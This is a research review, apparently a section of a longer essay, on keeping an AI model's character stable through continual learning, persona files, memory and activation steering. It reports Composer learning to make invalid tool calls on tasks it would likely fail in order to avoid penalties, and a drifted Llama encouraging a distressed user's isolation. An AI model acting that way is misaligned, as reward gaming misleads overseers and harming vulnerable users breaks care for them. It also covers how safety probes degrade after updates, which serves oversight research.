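Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026) that self-distillation doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. They tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method related to SDFT. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), the main difference is that SDPO's teacher receives feedback such as error messages, while SDFT's receives known correct information.

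Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With SDPO, its score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. The model learned mathematics more slowly with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and rewards the better ones, but after all four stages it still scored above the original model in every category.

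Those SDPO results came from a version with a frozen teacher. Another version let the teacher follow the student:

new teacher weights = (1 − α) × old teacher weights + α × student weights

With α at 5%, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. At that rate, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 100 updates, so the teacher can absorb an accidental habit from the student and then train the student on it. SDFT normally uses a moving teacher too, so this is a concern for character, although Wang and colleagues didn't test SDFT.

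They also explain why a frozen teacher isn't always enough. Suppose a model's answers to a question are correct and polite 30% of the time, correct and curt 10%, and wrong 60%. If training rewards only correctness, the smallest change that makes every answer correct keeps the ratio of polite to curt correct answers at three to one. The new model is then 0.92 nats from the old one. Now suppose the teacher is given a curt solution, and its answers are all correct but curt 75% of the time. A student that copies it is just as accurate but 1.47 nats from the old model. The extra 0.55 nats come entirely from a change of manner that the task didn't require.

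By the same reasoning, developers can check that the teacher keeps the intended character after reading the new material, and rewrite the material if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem, but Thinking Machines note that it is poor at teaching new knowledge. A flawed reward can also change a model's habits, as it did with Composer's clarifying questions.

### Repeating character training before each release

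If every update does some damage, developers can add a repair step to each one. Thinking Machines proposes alternating between training on new data and distilling from an earlier version of the model. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a small amount of character training before each daily release, in a cycle like the one Cursor uses for Composer.

The essay's main reason is that developers choose their own training data carefully but have less control over what a model learns at work. People whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about their time, and a model could learn similar habits from its tasks. In a small example, Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received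 no penalty. Character training might weaken such a habit each evening, but the next day's rewards would strengthen it again until someone corrected the rewards.

A simple calculation shows what repetition can achieve. Suppose a day's learning lowers the rate at which an assistant asks before deleting files by c percentage points, and the evening's training closes a fraction r of the total gap from the original model. The gap after each repair eventually settles at

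remaining gap = c × (1 − r) ÷ r

If c is 2 and r is one half, the assistant settles 2 points below its original rate. Without repairs, it would lose 60 points in 30 days. This requires a fixed teacher. If each evening's teacher were the previous day's model, the repair would recover only half of that day's loss, and the assistant would still lose 30 points in 30 days. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for character training that is much harder to override by fine-tuning, which would reduce c.

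Restoring a character that a teacher model already has could be much quicker than training it the first time. In a test by Thinking Machines, a model needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning to acquire a mathematical skill, but distillation transferred the skill to the original model in fewer than ten. Nobody has measured whether character can be restored this quickly over a long series of updates.

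A fixed teacher also restores old faults. Suppose the January version of an assistant flatters users in 30% of relevant conversations, and developers have since reduced this to 10%. With the January version as the teacher, a flattering reply scores log(0.3/0.1), or +1.10, and a frank one scores log(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. Training on these scores would push the rate back towards 30%. It could also undo habits that users had deliberately taught the model and, if the prompts touched on recent events, penalise correct answers that the January version didn't know.

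Developers could reduce these drawbacks by choosing prompts that bring out only the traits they want to restore. They could also give the teacher a written description of the intended character, as *Open Character Training* did, so that it scores answers against the description as well as its old habits. Or they could occasionally replace the teacher with a newer version that has passed tests of character. Wang and colleagues found some support for this last option in their work on skills. Replacing a continuously updated teacher with one updated only every ten steps raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. With character, however, any drift that the tests missed would become part of the new standard at each replacement.

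## Memory: keeping character in stored text

Most ways of protecting a model's character during training reduce its ability to learn. Developers can avoid this trade-off by freezing the weights and letting an agent learn through text. An agent here is a language model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model's input, runs its tools and saves its notes. Letta, a company that makes software for such agents, argued in December 2025 that an agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, so two copies of one model can act like different agents if their contexts differ. New text can't overwrite anything in the weights. But if an agent's character is stored as text, that text has to be in the model's input every time and keep having the same effect.

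### What the harness puts in the context window

The harness begins with the system prompt. In many agents, part of this prompt comes from a persona file, a short document describing the agent's role, manner and limits. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that keeps the persona in a file named SOUL.md. Another file, MEMORY.md, indexes what the agent has learned across sessions, and a third layer holds instructions for the current project. The persona stays fixed for the life of the agent, while the memory grows and the project layer changes with the work. The designers keep these layers separate because they think mixing identity with accumulated knowledge makes behaviour shift unpredictably as the memory grows.

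*How does memory work in Letta?*, a post on Letta's forum, distinguishes core memory, which is always in context and which the agent can edit, from external memory, which the agent retrieves on demand. If a user mentions a trip to Lima, the agent can search external memory for past conversations about Lima. That search would not find a note about being patient, so a persona belongs in core memory.

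When a history grows too long for the window, the harness uses compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces most of the history. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that compaction and note-taking are functionally the same, because in both a model writes compressed information for a later instance. A summary of a coding session will probably list the changed files and the remaining bugs, but it is less likely to record how tactfully the agent told the user about the bugs.

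### From a stored description to conduct

Remembering events is different from behaving consistently. Suppose an agent's notes record that a user got a budget wrong on Tuesday, and its persona file describes it as pointing out mistakes plainly and kindly. On Friday the same user shares a grant application with the wrong deadline. The note about the budget doesn't help the model decide how to respond. To follow the persona file, the model has to recognise the wrong deadline as the kind of mistake the file covers and work out how to point it out plainly and kindly. It might write that the deadline is the 3rd, not the 13th, so the application has to go out today, but that the rest is ready.

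When the user makes another mistake the following week, the model starts again from the same sentence in the file. Friday's good answer has not strengthened any habit, because the weights have not changed. The result therefore depends on whether the text is there and on how well it works:

p(conduct) = p(text present) × p(conduct | text present) + p(text absent) × p(conduct | text absent)

Suppose the model points out mistakes kindly 95% of the time with the file and 60% without it. If the harness supplies the file on 90% of turns, the overall rate is 91.5%. That rate can drop because the file goes missing or because it loses its effect while present.

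### When the persona file goes missing

In February 2026, an always-on agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul. When its user greeted it on Discord, it referred to Paul as someone else and said it could not send messages on Discord. Between conversations, the harness had been waking the agent with automated "heartbeat" messages to check whether anything needed doing.

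*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the loss of a persona to a fault in the harness, which supplied the persona when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, although the conversation history was intact. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona, but the failure never appeared in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, even in a replay of the original conversation.

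A controlled experiment tested the effect of this fault. In 40 sessions, the model received the persona only on the first turn, then one to 15 heartbeats, then a message from the user. In 37 of them it failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party or answering the user with the standard reply to a heartbeat. It failed in none of the 20 sessions where it received the persona on every turn. The number of heartbeats hardly mattered, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed.

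Recent conversation could maintain the persona for a while without the persona text. In 20 sessions where the text was missing but a recent exchange with a person contained many details of the persona, the model never treated Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro put the text back into the system prompt in 25 sessions, and the model returned to being Paul in all of them.

Sometimes the change showed only when the agent was asked who it was. In further sessions, the user contradicted the agent until it was chatting normally again, then asked who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona throughout. These counts use categories revised after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). In another test, where the user's message did not name Paul, none of the ten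 agents behaved oddly, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly.

Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion. The model's history as Paul was still in the context window, but that was not enough to keep it in the role. The study covers one model and one harness. Asking an agent who it is tests how it describes itself, and an agent that calls itself Claude could still behave like Paul. Later versions of the harness supply the persona on every turn by default.

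### Drift in long sessions

Accumulated text can also change a model's manner when nothing is missing. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers who used coding agents in their own work. The researchers copied a session at chosen points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded it, so the question could not affect the session itself. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the standard assistant). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length:

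drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Of 23 models tested on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Among the models tested at all 12 points in the session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Across 169 compactions in the full collection, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which was within the range the researchers had set in advance as no real change. Drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly after that.

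A model counted as drifted if it named Python as its favourite language instead of explaining that it has no preferences. This is a change of manner and gives little evidence about honesty or care. The size of the effect depended on the judge. In the full collection, the main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but five judges disagreed even about the gap's direction. Measures that needed no judge gave firmer evidence of a change: after the real session, several models wrote much longer answers, and some broke an instruction to reply with a single command. Claude had written the session that the 23 models read, so the non-Claude models may have picked up its style.

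Length alone does not seem to cause drift. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) studied an agent named Ada, whose persona file contains values, a description of its voice and sample replies. Ada's answers to different questions seemed to become more alike as the context grew when Tanner filled it with one repeated bureaucratic passage, but there was no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens when the text was varied. The study covered only this agent, which had also contributed to the research.

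Putting a persona into the weights makes it less dependent on text. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) had three large open models play real members of a school board, a district council and an appeals court in long simulated meetings. Some versions had only a prompt describing the person, while others were also fine-tuned on transcripts of real meetings. The study measured how much a classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker from each remark changed between the first and last tenths of a meeting. The average change was 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, which gave the smaller change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

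The advantage is modest, and much of the remaining change in the fine-tuned models was an improvement, because they became easier to recognise during the meeting. Removing the prompt was a more direct test. A second set of classifiers accepted 29% of the prompted models' remarks as the real person's when the models had the full prompt, and 8% when it was removed. For the fine-tuned models, the share fell from 57% to 29%. The fine-tuned models therefore did as well on this measure without a prompt as the other models did with the full prompt.

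### Reminding a model of its persona

If a persona fades during a conversation, the harness can remind the model of it. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it the desired reply format. This brought nearly all the models close to the top score, but the reminder nearly stated the judge's criteria. On new format tests, an exchange with the same structure but no persona worked just as well.

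Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared different times to remind a model of its persona and different things to tell it. In each of 1,200 conversations, one of four models played a student with ADHD describing the school day to a friend over 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, and others had them only when the score had moved too far from its first value. Each reminder stayed in the context window for a single reply.

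| What the harness added | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| A two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| A specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

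Sending reminders in response to drift worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule, probably because the persona has already faded by the time a monitor detects the drift. It also usually took at least as many reminders as the three on the schedule. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. For the specific corrections, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote a few sentences about what to express more or less strongly, in effect doing part of the work of turning the persona description into behaviour.

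The 87% applies only to the period after the reminders began. Over the whole conversation, the average score still fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections, compared with 19.9 without reminders. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the list of symptoms the judges rated, so its corrections were tailored to the evaluation. Traits missing from the list might have drifted as before. Leins and colleagues left out milder personas because earlier work had found that they hardly drift, so a persona close to a model's default manner may need few reminders.

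### Stored text against weight updates

The evidence for stored text is stronger when the aim is to remember what happened. *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIFESTATE-BENCH, a test in which a model plays a character through successive episodes of either *Hamlet* with the names changed or a newly written script. After each episode, the model answers questions about who it is, what has happened and how its relationships have changed.

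With Llama 3.1 8B and *Hamlet*, overall accuracy was 58.0% when the context window contained all the earlier episodes and 47.0% when it contained summaries of them. Training the episodes into the weights with LoRA gave 25.6%, and a method for editing individual facts gave 21.9%. Accuracy was much higher with the full text than with LoRA on questions about relationships (43.7% and 22.7%), but only slightly higher on questions about the character's own identity (74.2% and 69.1%). Accuracy generally fell as the story went on, regardless of method.

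These questions test knowledge of a story. A model could know that Hamlet has quarrelled with his mother and still sound nothing like him. Fan and colleagues also tried weight updates on only one small model, and better ways to update weights exist. In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation taught a model about recent disasters almost as well as putting the right article in its context window.

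### Memories also shape character

An agent's memories can hold part of its character even when its persona is kept in a separate file. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents on a simulated social network with no goals. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, then swapped either the personas or the memories between saved copies of the agents.

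In 20 pairs of agents, both kinds of swap moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. When an agent inside a running world restarted with another agent's accumulated state, it behaved like the other agent from its next turn.

One explanation is that the memories contained more than facts. An agent's account of its experiences also shows what it noticed and how it responded, which gives the model evidence about who it is supposed to be. The true details about Hitler's life had a similar effect when they appeared as the assistant's own answers. A developer who doesn't want memories to affect character could have the agent store plain facts in the third person, but Alisch and colleagues did not test this.

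### Gains and losses

The main advantage of stored text is that people can read and correct it. Suppose an agent writes down that its user hates being interrupted, and then stops asking before it deletes files. A developer can find the note and remove it, or restore last week's version of the memory. Letta notes that restoring earlier weights is much less practical, because modern models are too large to save a full copy after every small update.

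The most obvious drawback of keeping character in stored text is that it takes up space in the context window. The text missing from Paul's system prompt came to about 17,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens, only 2% of a 200,000-token window. Accumulated experience takes up far more. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, found that rereading past experience gave agents limited benefits, because much of it was irrelevant and the context window was too small.

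Entries can also become outdated or be wrong from the start. A note that a user wants short answers might date from one busy week and still make the agent curt a year later. Letta acknowledges that models are much better at using context than at writing notes that will be useful later, and that a long-lived agent's memory can degrade as a result. Because memories affect behaviour as much as personas do, anyone who can add to an agent's memory can change its character, even if they can't edit the persona file.

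Text is also easy to copy. This makes backups simple, but it lets someone duplicate an agent, along with whatever it has recorded about its user, in seconds. The copies then collect different memories. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes moving an agent to a new model from replicating it, and proposes rules about who may authorise its successor. These rules don't determine whether the successor has the same character.

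### The same file on a different model

Letta considers portability one advantage of text, because a company that replaces its model can keep everything the agent has written. The new model may still behave differently when given the same text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a new model can't use the internal values the old one computed from the conversation, so it has to process the text with its own weights. In the paper's example, a model writing a rhyme has reached "His hunger" and is already preparing to end the line with "rabbit". A model that takes over at that point has only the words so far and may end the line with "habit".

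Some experiments have given the same text to several models. When Alisch and colleagues ran their personas on Llama 4 Scout, the agents formed social networks broadly like those of the original Qwen model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they formed more connections and kept more lasting partners. In the simulated meetings of Merrill and Srivastava, classifiers labelled 26% to 38% of remarks as the real person's, depending on which model was given the prompt, although the margins of error were wide. The choice of model therefore seems to affect what a persona prompt produces, but neither result shows which of an agent's traits would persist if the model changed.

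The closest test of such a change moved an agent's work history from one model to another. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a series of related shopping, travel or research tasks and another finish it. They measured habits such as the length of search queries and calculated

shift = (new model with old history − new model with its own history) ÷ (old model − new model with its own history)

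New models that inherited an old model's history often took on its habits, good and bad. If the old model normally writes queries of 12 words and the new one writes 4, a new model that writes 10 after inheriting the history has a shift of 0.75, meaning it has moved three-quarters of the way to the old model's habit. The small Qwen3.5-4B completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks when it inherited the full history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but only 14.7% when it received summaries. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, summaries worked better than the full history (29.9% against 23.7%) because they passed on fewer of the weaker model's habits.

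A company that wants a new model to continue an agent's way of working may therefore need to keep some full examples of that work. If the old habits were poor, summaries are safer. But Choi and colleagues measured working habits, such as checking results and mentioning the budget, and their agents had no persona file.

No study seems to have given an established agent's persona file and memories to a new model and then tested that model's honesty, patience or other traits. The same formula could measure the result. Suppose the old model with the file asks before deleting files 95% of the time, and the new model does so 60% of the time without the file and 88% with it. The file has then made up 28 of the 35 percentage points between them, or 80%. The figure would probably vary by trait, since almost any model can follow an instruction to use short sentences, but how it interprets "kindly"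 depends on its own training.

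## Steering: holding character in place as the model runs

A persona file influences a model only through the activations it produces, and the same file can produce different activations in different models. Steering changes the activations directly. It takes up no room in the context window, so a compaction error can't remove it. But it relies on measurements made inside one version of a model, which can go out of date when the model learns something new.

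### Finding a trait direction

Researchers find the direction for a trait by comparing activations with and without it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Given a short description of a trait, such as flattery, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and one meant to suppress it. The target model then writes answers under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average each answer's activations over all its tokens at one layer and calculate

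v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

They try several layers and keep the direction that changes behaviour most.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, but anything that varies along with the trait remains. If the flattering answers are also longer, part of the direction will represent length.

To steer the model, software adds a multiple of the direction at every token:

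new activation = old activation + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In the textbook's example of a direction for evil, a model with α at 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme and harmful content with apparent enthusiasm. The textbook also reports that Feng and colleagues found a direction for each end of each Big Five trait. For nine of the ten directions, the measured trait rose almost linearly with α.

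Such smooth control is harder to get outside the setting where researchers found the direction. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions taken from prompts that asked for a particular style. The traits became much weaker when the steered models summarised texts or wrote emails. Combining up to four directions weakened the traits further and made the writing less coherent.

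Part of the problem is the way researchers find directions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared extracted directions with trained vectors across 18 models and nine behaviours, which included both traits and text transformations such as a cipher. The trained vectors scored an average of 0.68, against 0.17 for the best extracted direction. For traits, a score of 0 means no change from the original model. Both methods added vectors to the activations, so this operation can change behaviour far more than it does with extracted directions.

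### Acting only outside a normal range

Ordinary steering pushes on every token, including those where the model is already behaving as intended. Activation capping pushes only when the activation leaves a normal range. It first measures the activation's projection, which is how far the activation extends along a direction u of length 1:

p = activation · u

If the projection is below a chosen floor, the software adds just enough of u to bring it back up:

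new activation = old activation + max(floor − p, 0) × u

Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, the software adds 3 units of u to bring it to 5. If the projection is 6, the software adds nothing. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* contrasts this with ordinary steering, which always adds the same amount. Adding 3 units every time would also raise the 2 to 5, but it would raise the 6 to 9.

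Lu and colleagues developed capping for the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play. To set the floor, they measured projections in 912,000 answers from both the default assistant and models playing other roles. They tried four floors, and the best compromise between safety and ability was the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the projections fell below. That value was also close to the default assistant's average projection, so the cap probably makes small corrections to many ordinary answers as well as large corrections to strange ones.

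Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the middle or later part of the network.

### Which conversations cause drift

To find out when models leave their usual character, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about personal problems, and philosophical discussion of AI.

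All three tested models drifted only slightly when they helped with coding or writing. They moved much further from the assistant end of the axis when a user worked through emotional difficulties or pressed them about their own nature and self-awareness. This pattern held whichever AI model played the user. Coding may cause more drift over longer periods, since Ding and colleagues, using a different measure, found drift in real coding sessions.

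The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to its usual character. Messages in which users disclosed distress, demanded to know what the model experienced or asked it to write in a particular voice moved it away from that character.

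A model can therefore drift back to its usual assistant character. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it began to give unethical advice. After the user asked several practical questions, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the runs.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't always lead to them. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 openings, each combining a role with an unrelated question, and then made harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first answer was near the assistant end, the model rarely gave harmful answers.

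### What capping achieved

The main test of capping used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a harmful character and then asked it for something harmful. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of such prompts drew harmful answers, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% in relative terms, so a model that gave them 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time.

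The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better with some settings. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings by trying many on these same tests, so capping might work a little less well on new tests.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. The original model encouraged this and failed to recognise a mental health emergency. Given the same messages, the capped model suggested contact with other people and treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. The researchers do not claim that its answers were the best possible.

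In the replays, capping prevented some of the worst results of drift. But the users were simulated, and neither model was among the most capable of its time or had its reasoning mode switched on. The researchers say that using the method in commercial products is an open challenge.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, the full version of their study of Big Five traits, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a trait. Prompting gave the model examples of all five traits and an instruction to adopt one. Fine-tuning used a separate LoRA add-on for each trait, and steering used directions extracted from contrasting answers. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B as percentage-point changes from the unmodified model, averaged over the five traits.

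| Method | Success at showing the trait | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Agent tasks (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +69 | −7 | +8 |
| Fine-tuning | +74 | −7 | −6 |
| Steering | +39 | −26 | −7 |

Steering produced the weakest traits in this model and damaged knowledge the most, although Handa and colleagues describe it as a middle course between the other two methods. Steering towards agreeableness lowered the MMLU score by 45 points, and towards conscientiousness by 43. Openness was hard to produce with any method. Its steering direction overlapped with the one for conscientiousness, and even a corrected direction raised openness by only 10 points.

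Fine-tuning lowered performance more in some models than in others. In Llama 3 8B, prompting and fine-tuning each lowered the MMLU score by less than two points on average. The study has no comparable steering results for Llama.

These figures probably don't show steering at its best. The researchers tried only four layers, ran each benchmark once and used a very small model. They also tested single answers, which favours prompting, because a prompted trait can fade or disappear over a long conversation. In *Open Character Training*, models with prompted personas often dropped them when told to, while models with trained personas mostly kept them. Lambert ranks prompting, steering and training in increasing order of effect and effort. The Gemma results support ranking training highest but not ranking steering above prompting.

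Capping reduced ability much less than steering did in this comparison. One likely reason is that ordinary steering keeps changing activations while the model answers an exam question, whereas capping changes an activation only when it is outside the normal range. But capping was also tested with a different direction and on much larger models, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the method.

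### Steering during training

Developers can also use a trait direction to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait during an update. This method, called preventative steering, adds the direction to the model's activations during training. According to Lambert's textbook, the weights then don't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose that predicting the curt prose of the pump repair manual well requires a projection of 5 along a direction for curtness, and that the model's normal projection is 2. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the other 3 units. If the software adds those 3 units during training, the model can learn how to repair the pump without its weights changing to make it curt. The developer then removes the addition, and the projection returns to 2. Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle, but makes the addition through the prompt.

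The result depends on how much the software adds. If it added 5 units, training would adjust the weights to subtract 2, and the model would end up less curt than before. The method also protects only against traits for which someone has found a direction, so an assistant protected against curtness could still learn to flatter.

The textbook describes how developers can use the same directions to screen training data, by measuring how far each example's activations differ from the model's normal ones along a trait direction. A company that retrains its model on records of its work could use this to remove examples likely to change the model's character. Before the model starts its answer, developers can also predict how strongly a trait will appear in it by projecting the activations at the prompt's last token onto the trait direction.

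Steering can also enter the weights by accident. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on the output of steered models. The students' activations moved in the steering direction within the first 1,000 training steps, even when that direction was chosen at random. If a company steers its assistant towards warmth and then trains the next version on the assistant's conversations, the new weights may already supply some of that warmth. Ordinary steering at the old strength would then make the assistant warmer than intended, while capping would add only the warmth that was still missing.

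A trait can also be put into the weights deliberately in a form that developers can adjust. They train a LoRA add-on for a single trait and multiply it by a number s:

new weights = W + sBA

With s at 0 the add-on is off, at 1 it has its full trained effect, and at 0.5 it has roughly half. A negative value can reverse the trait. Scaling an add-on is closely related to steering, since a LoRA add-on of width 1 adds a multiple of a fixed direction to a layer's output. In LoRA, however, training both finds the direction and determines when to apply it. Like the weight differences in *Personality Vector*, the add-ons become less reliable at strong settings or when developers combine several.

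### Whether a direction survives an update

A trait direction describes the activations produced by a particular set of weights, so it may no longer match the trait if an update changes those weights.

The best evidence that directions last comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted directions for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished, post-trained model, although later ones generally worked better. The early directions kept working through nearly all of pretraining and all of post-training, which together change a model far more than a weekly update does.

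The early directions worked even though they were not very accurate, with a cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining that started at about 0.3. At that similarity, moving an activation 10 units along the old direction moves it 3 units along the new one. It also moves the activation about 9.5 units at right angles to the new direction, and this sideways movement could have side effects. The researchers had to adjust the steering strength to the typical size of activations in the model they were steering. In a second model, Apertus 8B, most early directions still worked after post-training, but those for evil had almost no effect.

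*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found similar persistence in vectors trained to improve a model's mathematics rather than shape its character. The vectors usually kept some of their benefit when the researchers moved them to a close relative of the original model, such as its instruction-tuned version.

The evidence against relying on old directions comes mostly from probes, which read activations without changing them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to recognise content such as harmful requests and private information, then tested the same probes after updating the models. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

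After fine-tuning with LoRA or a similar method, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, caused such a drop in only about 2%. The frequency of drops also depended on what the probe was meant to recognise. Across all the updates, 57% of privacy probe tests showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes related to refusal.

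The information was usually still there. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, which means the relevant direction had moved. Duan could also repair the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labelled examples.

Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering all of it required a more complicated correction. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) found that instruction tuning reorganised activations in 11 families of models, by up to five times as much as a standard measure detected. It warns that such changes could make steering directions unreliable.

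These results are compatible because a push in roughly the right direction can still strengthen a trait, while a probe has to separate activations that may differ only slightly. Capping involves both steps, since it measures the projection and pushes only if the value is below a floor. Suppose the floor is 5 and the assistant's normal projection is 6. If an update lowers all projections by 2 without changing behaviour, the normal value becomes 4 and the cap will interfere with ordinary answers. If the update instead raises them all by 3, the normal value becomes 9, and the cap will not correct an activation that has drifted down to 6, because it is still above the floor. An old direction may therefore still work for steering after its old floor has become useless for capping.

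Even an edit that stays in place may stop working. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models by strengthening a direction for brevity. When asked for brief answers, the edited models wrote an average of 61 tokens, down from 108. They then trained the edited models further on general instructions and answers. Three Llama models stayed at least as brief as they were before this training, while Qwen3 14B lost about 70% of the effect and SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it.

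Across all the experiments, including those on refusals, further training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the edit; other changes to the weights altered the models' behaviour. Checking that a steering edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that the trait is still there. The models lost more of the edited behaviour when the training pushed harder against it, and reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the answers brief in all five models.

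### What to measure again

After each update, developers should first measure the trait without steering, since the update may have strengthened or weakened it. They then need to check the direction, the steering strength, the best layers and, for capping, the floor. Finally, they should test the steered model's behaviour and general ability, because a direction that looks right can still have the wrong effect.

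*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a way to rebuild a known direction in another model without starting again from labelled examples. The researchers describe the direction by its relation to the activations for a shared set of inputs, called anchors, then run the anchors through the other model to find the matching direction. The method is meant for moving directions between model families, but a developer could try it on two versions of one model.

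If an update makes an assistant colder and the developer recalibrates the normal range using the new assistant's answers, capping will preserve the colder manner. Distillation has the same problem when the teacher is updated to match the student. One precaution is to keep a fixed set of answers from the original assistant and run them through each new version. The activations then show how the new weights represent the old character, rather than how the new assistant behaves.

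### A trait without judgement

Steering can make a trait stronger without making a model any better at telling when the trait is appropriate. Suppose an assistant criticises 60% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. Steering towards candour might raise the log-odds of criticism, log[p/(1 − p)], by 2 for every plan. The assistant would then criticise 92% of the flawed plans, but also 28% of the sound ones. Better judgement would raise only the first rate, but that requires recognising which plans are flawed, and adding the same amount to every plan's log-odds doesn't help the model do that.

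Lambert recalls an extreme example from 2024. For one day, Anthropic offered a version of Claude with one internal feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, turned up. When a user asked for a love story, Claude wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. It could still write a story, but it included the bridge even where it didn't belong.

Capping is more selective, but it depends on only one number. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on their axis, although the demon gives more harmful answers, so a cap pulls both back by a similar amount. Capping also doesn't distinguish accidental drift from a voice that a novelist asked the model to take on.

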